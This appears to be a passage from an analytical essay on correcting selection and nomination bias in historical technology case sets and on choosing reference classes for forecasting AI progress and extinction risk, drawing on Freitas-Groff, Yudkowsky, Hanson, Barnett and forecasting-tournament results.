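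Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy's *Identification of and correction for publication bias* shows that repeated experiments can help measure the bias. If researchers repeat a set of published experiments and report every result, they can compare the new estimates with the originals and work out how strongly publication depended on the original results. A similar comparison could work for historical cases. Someone could measure r in one industry by drawing a random sample of its technologies, asking people to suggest jumps in the same industry, and comparing the two sets. That value might not apply to other industries, but it would be better than a guess.

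Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, averages the results of many models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The default version in one statistics program combines six selection functions with models like PET-PEESE. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) tested RoBMA against other methods on a large collection of simulated data. For every method except RoBMA, a statistically significant result was nearly as likely when there was no effect as when there was one. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, but the simulated data follow designs from four earlier studies, which reduces the risk that the test favours it.

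Mathur cites simulations in which RoBMA did worse than no correction when researchers had also tried several analyses and reported the most impressive one. The methods can also disagree about the same data, as in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), where a selection model made a smaller correction than PET-PEESE. The paper also tested what would happen if studies with significant results in the expected direction were four times as likely to be published as the rest, a sensitivity analysis much like the one for r.

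Mathur's worst-case method leaves out every study that found a significant effect in the expected direction and analyses only the rest. In 99 trials of a gentler needle for lumbar punctures, the needle appeared to halve the risk of headache. When Mathur kept only the 68 trials without a significant benefit, the reduction was still 29 percent, so publication bias probably can't explain the whole effect. In the same analysis of a group of cancer drugs, the apparent benefit disappeared. The method still assumes that among the studies it keeps, those with larger effects were no more likely to be published.

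Historical case sets rarely have the data these methods need. A disappointing drug trial still provides an estimate of the drug's effect, but a technology coded as "no jump" provides only a zero. Applying Mathur's method to the AI Impacts trends would drop the 12 with large robust jumps, and the share of such jumps among the other 26 is 0 percent by definition.

Combining the shares from several case sets would not solve the problem. *Efficacy and safety of nab-paclitaxel*, a meta-analysis of a cancer drug, explains that the usual funnel-plot methods for detecting missing studies work badly for proportions. A proportion has no obvious "positive" direction, and its variance shrinks as it approaches 0 or 100 percent, which can make the funnel lopsided even when no studies are missing.

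AI Impacts measured the size of each jump in years, which is a kind of effect size, but gave no standard errors. Even if it had, a standard error calculated for one curve wouldn't include the uncertainty about which curve to use, which mattered so much for the *Great Eastern*. The chance of inclusion also depends on different things, since a journal may reject a study because its result is not statistically significant, but people forget technologies for many other reasons.

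### A variable that affects only inclusion

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for samples in which the same hidden factors affect both the outcome and the chance of being observed. Wages are the standard example, because researchers observe them only for people with jobs, and people who could earn more may be more likely to work.

Heckman's method has two stages. The first uses data on everyone, employed or not, to estimate each person's chance of working. The second estimates wages among those who work, adding a term calculated from the first stage to correct for the people missing from the wage data. For a historical case set, the first stage would use a reference list to estimate each technology's chance of inclusion, and the second would estimate the size of jumps among the technologies in the set.

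The method works best with a variable that affects inclusion but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the equations and the distribution of the hidden factors. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that such a variable is often impossible to find and proposes a more flexible model that doesn't need one.

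Fame would not qualify, because a jump can make a technology famous. The inventor's language is a little better, since people who answer questions in English probably know more about inventions from English-speaking countries. But those countries may also have had more or fewer jumps than others. The accidental loss of an archive might help in studying survivorship bias, if the accident was unrelated to the technologies the archive recorded.

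Researchers can sometimes create the variable themselves. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) mentions an American housing experiment in which researchers randomly chose how hard to try to contact each participant for a later survey, which affected who answered but not how their lives had gone. A collector of historical cases could do something similar by showing contributors a random half of the technologies on a reference list before asking for suggestions. The list could affect which technologies they suggest, but not whether those technologies jumped in the past.

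Suppose the list has 1,000 technologies, and 40 of the 500 in each half jumped. Without prompts, contributors suggest 20 of the 40 jumps and 23 of the 460 steady technologies. With prompts, they suggest 36 of the 40 jumps and 276 of the 460 steady technologies.

| | Not prompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies on the list | 500 | 500 |
| Suggested | 43 | 312 |
| Jumps among those suggested | 20 | 36 |
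| Share of jumps among those suggested | 47% | 12% |
| Worst-case range for the base rate | 4–95% | 7–45% |

As coverage rises from 9 to 62 percent of the technologies, the share of jumps falls from 47 to 12 percent. This drop would reveal the nomination bias even to someone who didn't know the true rate of 8 percent. A researcher could use the drop to estimate the share at full coverage with Heckman's method or, more cautiously, bound the share with Manski's approach. Because the technologies were prompted at random, both halves should have about the same base rate, so the narrower range of 7 to 45 percent applies to the whole list, apart from sampling error.

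A collector who can't randomise could at least record how much effort each suggestion took, such as whether it came at once or only after a third reminder. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) uses a similar measure, people's reluctance to take part in a survey, to correct for nonresponse. If reluctant participants answer differently from eager ones, people who never responded may differ even more. The correction was substantial for a few of the eight questions studied, including one on life satisfaction, but negligible for most. The same missing people can therefore bias the results for one question much more than for another, so a value of r measured for sudden jumps would not necessarily apply to false alarms, even if the same contributors had suggested both.

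## Whether AI belongs to the population sampled

Better sampling and weighting can make a case set more representative of its population, but they can't show that AI belongs to that population. Suppose AI Impacts had measured every technological trend in history and found that 8 percent had a large jump. Someone who thinks AI is unlike other technologies could accept that figure and still ignore it when forecasting AI. On the imaginary island, switching from all technologies to electrical ones raised the estimate from one in five to two in five. For the risk of extinction from AI, switching the reference class can change the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand.

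### The case for starting from a base rate

Psychologists call a forecast based on the record of similar cases an *outside view*, and one based on the details of the case at hand an *inside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so they base their forecasts on plans and scenarios and are too optimistic. Freitas-Groff quotes their view that when people use both methods with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". If Kahneman and Lovallo are right, the feeling that AI has no precedent is weak evidence that it has none, because people feel the same way about ordinary projects.

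An outside view is only a starting point. In a McKinsey Quarterly article, Kahneman describes guessing a woman's height from the average for women in her city, then adjusting the guess after learning that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team. He also recalls comparing one of his own projects with those of other teams. The comparison gave a grim forecast that proved very accurate, which he calls a fluke. In general, he says, the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

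Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* applies reference class forecasting to transport projects, where planners can often look up how comparable projects turned out. Forecasters can't do this for superhuman AI because there are no earlier cases to look up.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff agrees that superhuman AI is unprecedented in a sense, but he collected several classes of events that its arrival might belong to. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The table shows his weighted averages for five classes, including the threatening inventions he took from Wikipedia's timeline.

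| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance that a danger such as an asteroid or biological warfare kills everyone | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people, extrapolated from past incidents | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction, given that none has | 3.9% |
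| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |

The last figure is about 1,200 times the first. By comparison, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for AI Impacts' 32 percent figure is 2.5 times the lower end, and for Mizrahi's second random sample it is about seven times the lower end. Collecting more cases would narrow these intervals but wouldn't help anyone choose between asteroids and intelligent species.

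The estimate can also change greatly within a single class. About half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only species in the class, the rate is 50 percent. Freitas-Groff found no sign that any other ape had caused an extinction, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25 percent, and averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in how clever an animal has to be to count as a precedent for AI.

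Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which assumptions a high or low estimate needs. He concludes in his survey that the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. He gave that class the most weight. Readers who reject his final number can still use the survey to locate the disagreement, which is largely about whether the arrival of AI would be more like the arrival of a new species than like an asteroid.

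The classes themselves came partly from analogies people had already used, so they are open to nomination bias. Someone looking for precedents for superhuman AI will think of humans and gorillas sooner than of the many species that reached a new habitat and changed it very little.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepts the experiments behind the outside view but doubts that they apply to AI. His *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished.

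For a task such as writing another essay, it makes sense to ignore the plan and ask what happened last time. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, and much the same causes affect them all. He argues that neither is true of an AI that improves itself.

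He illustrates the problem with three classes that people have proposed for such an AI:

- A commenter called taw put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true.
- The economist Robin Hanson put it among the rare occasions when growth sped up: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the growth rates, Hanson estimated that the next economy would double in size every one or two weeks.
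- Yudkowsky himself could have put it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would make any forecast of continuity look absurdly cautious.

Hanson's class has four members and Yudkowsky's has two, so neither could give a precise rate even if everyone accepted that AI belonged to it. Yudkowsky adds that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged to the matching class. He would rather reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

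Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument. He saw inside and outside views as lying on a continuum and cared about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Because "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also summaries that leave out detail, he suggested checking how well earlier forecasts that relied on them turned out. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels, and thought the step from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak. The suggestions complement each other, since removing the labels exposes a superficial likeness and checking the track record tests whether the causal reasoning that replaces it is any better.

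Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had gone further and told Hanson that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent and identically distributed. That is too strict, because transport projects differ a great deal in size and design, yet their record can still improve a forecast. A looser requirement is that the forecaster has no good reason to expect the new case to differ from the others in a particular direction. If there is one, as with the basketball player's mother, the forecaster can adjust the base rate. For AI, people disagree about the size of the adjustment, and the base rate is of little use if the adjustment might be a factor of a thousand.

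### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on the inevitability of technology, made a similar complaint in 2024 about analogies for AI risk. He collected comparisons of AI with aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, among others. In one, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned people who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off their faces once grown. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered equally valid.

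He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a carefully raised AI could turn on people. But he sees no reason to think the chimpanzee is a better guide to how likely that is than the retriever, and he suspects that people choose whichever animal suits their conclusion. This is selection on the outcome again, because the person choosing an animal already knows how it behaves as an adult. Counting animals would not settle which is the better guide either. People raise far more dogs than chimpanzees, but that matters only if training an AI is more like breeding dogs than like taming a wild animal.

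Barnett wants people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. He expects companies to shape AIs to fill roles in human society and customers to select the ones they trust, though he presents this as a picture rather than an argument. A reader objected that extrapolating from current trends is also an analogy, with less of the reasoning made explicit. Barnett's expectation does assume that future AIs will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. But other people can check it against present systems, whereas a chimpanzee's behaviour will stay the same whatever AI developers do.

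### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

In defence of base rates, *But AI is Different* (2026) argues that people who fear AI can dismiss any precedent by imagining a more powerful system. A sceptic might point out that societies controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. They can answer that a superintelligence would be more capable than those people and would not share their broadly human goals. Nothing that present systems do can refute this answer, because it concerns a system that nobody has built. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 percent.

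The essay adds that experts with full archives still disagree about past events, such as how much the internet contributed to economic output, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. One commenter, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the question, replied that this applies equally to people who confidently class AI with past technology panics, which seems right. The commenter added that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the stakes are unequal, but this depends on what would be lost by being cautious.

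Some versions of the claim that AI differs from earlier technologies are indeed untestable. For example, no observation could count against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around any obstacle. Drago made the same complaint about the opposite side's claim that people always build decisive technologies. But if the claim is that AI differs because it can do the research that improves it, others can look for that ability and measure it.

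Whether AI is different also depends on what is being forecast. Another reader of *But AI is Different* thought earlier technologies were a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but neither had a clear mechanism for doing so. A person can therefore consistently use the history of electricity to forecast how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, but ignore that history when forecasting whether AI will replace doctors.

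### What one bomb can show

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Mizrahi quotes, distinguishes two ways of generalising from cases. In the first, a researcher draws a random sample from a population, and the conclusion becomes more reliable as the sample grows. In the second, the researcher relies on a cause that all the cases share, so the number of cases matters much less and one well-understood case may be enough.

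Nuclear weapons are a weak precedent for an AI jump if we generalise in the first way. Of the 38 AI Impacts trends, 12 have a large robust jump, and the bomb accounts for one of them. Without the bomb, the share would have been 11 out of 38, or 29 percent, instead of 32 percent. The size of the jump and the quality of the records don't affect this share.

If we generalise in the second way, the bomb could be a strong precedent, but only if AI shares the cause. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits causes an average of k more to split. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in all, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction can grow until the fuel or its arrangement changes. AI research could grow in a similar way if each improvement sped up the work enough to produce more than one further improvement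 of the same size.

Finding out whether that is happening requires evidence from AI research, not more data on ships or bridges. In 1939, three years before anyone built a working reactor, physicists measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. AI researchers would need a comparable measurement. *But AI is Different* argues that progress depends on building more computing hardware, which cleverer software can't do by itself. This is a reason to expect a low k, and it is a much more useful objection than saying that most technologies improve gradually, because it addresses the proposed cause.

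The second method fails if the researcher picks the wrong cause, which is hard to detect from a single case. If the bomb's power came mainly from a richer source of energy, as AI Impacts thinks, the better question is whether AI has a similarly rich new source of capability.

### Choosing a class less arbitrarily

People will probably never agree on one correct class for AI, but they can make the choice harder to bias by naming the shared feature before looking at outcomes. Someone who chooses "technologies that took over work people did with their minds" would then have to include every case that fits, such as calculators and chess programs, even those that weaken the argument. There should also be a proposed explanation of how the feature affects the outcome. Editors' fears don't make a machine dangerous, so "technologies that frightened newspaper editors" would be a poor class even though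 it is clearly defined.

Forecasters can also report several classes with a weight for each. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which AI experts gave an average 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24 percent to that of agriculture, and 11 percent to that of the rise of humans. Nine months earlier, they had expected a slightly smaller impact. These answers measure importance and don't directly measure danger, but they show readers how much weight forecasters give each comparison and how the weights change.

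Separate figures show how much each class contributes to a risk estimate, which may not be clear from an average. Suppose a reader gives 90 percent of the weight to Freitas-Groff's known extinction threats and 10 percent to newly intelligent species. The combined risk is 0.67 percent, and more than 99 percent of it comes from the second class. The reader should therefore focus mainly on whether 10 percent is the right weight.

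### Testing classes on recent AI

A third step is to test which class would have predicted recent developments, such as those in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030. Many of those who gave low figures cited the base rate of one problem solved in 25 years. Those who gave high figures mostly ignored the base rate or said that AI changed the situation.

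That base rate was already open to dispute. A rate of one solution every 25 years gives about an 18 percent chance of another within five years. But the forecaster Dan Mayland points out in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the problems had existed for roughly 100 years on average. One solution in 700 problem-years gives only about a 4 percent chance that any of the six remaining problems will be solved within five years. Mayland himself forecast 40 percent for 2030, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company was close to solving one.

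In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alpöge's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. If one problem were solved every 25 years on average, the chance of two or more solutions within 14 months of the survey would have been about 1 in 900, so the record of human mathematicians was evidently the wrong reference class for AI.

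The official scoring may suggest otherwise, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Neither solution can count by 2027, so people who gave that date a very low probability will score well.

A 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) provides a broader test than this one question. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. But both groups expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the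 superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Treating AI and green hydrogen as one class of promising new technologies would therefore have led to a wrong forecast for at least one of them.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports using a technology's own recent record as one of its reference classes, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about slow changes. Later forecasts of AI were closer to the results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7, but forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

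The same kind of test can apply to broader claims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its economic and social effects to come slowly, because adoption takes longer than invention. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of their predictions have already proved false. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this matches the experience of a team member who is a doctor near San Francisco. The study is relevant evidence about the speed of adoption, but the team member is a nominated case from a region where doctors probably adopted AI unusually early.

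A reference class that predicts short-range results well may still be the wrong one for forecasting catastrophes such as extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Some classes yield predictions that people could check before any extinction. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might control after 50 years. The average was 6 percent if AI resembles a newly intelligent species and 20 percent if it resembles governments and corporations. Asteroids and supernovae provide no basis for such an estimate. Measuring how much property, computing power and decision-making people hand over to AI systems would therefore help to show which comparison fails.
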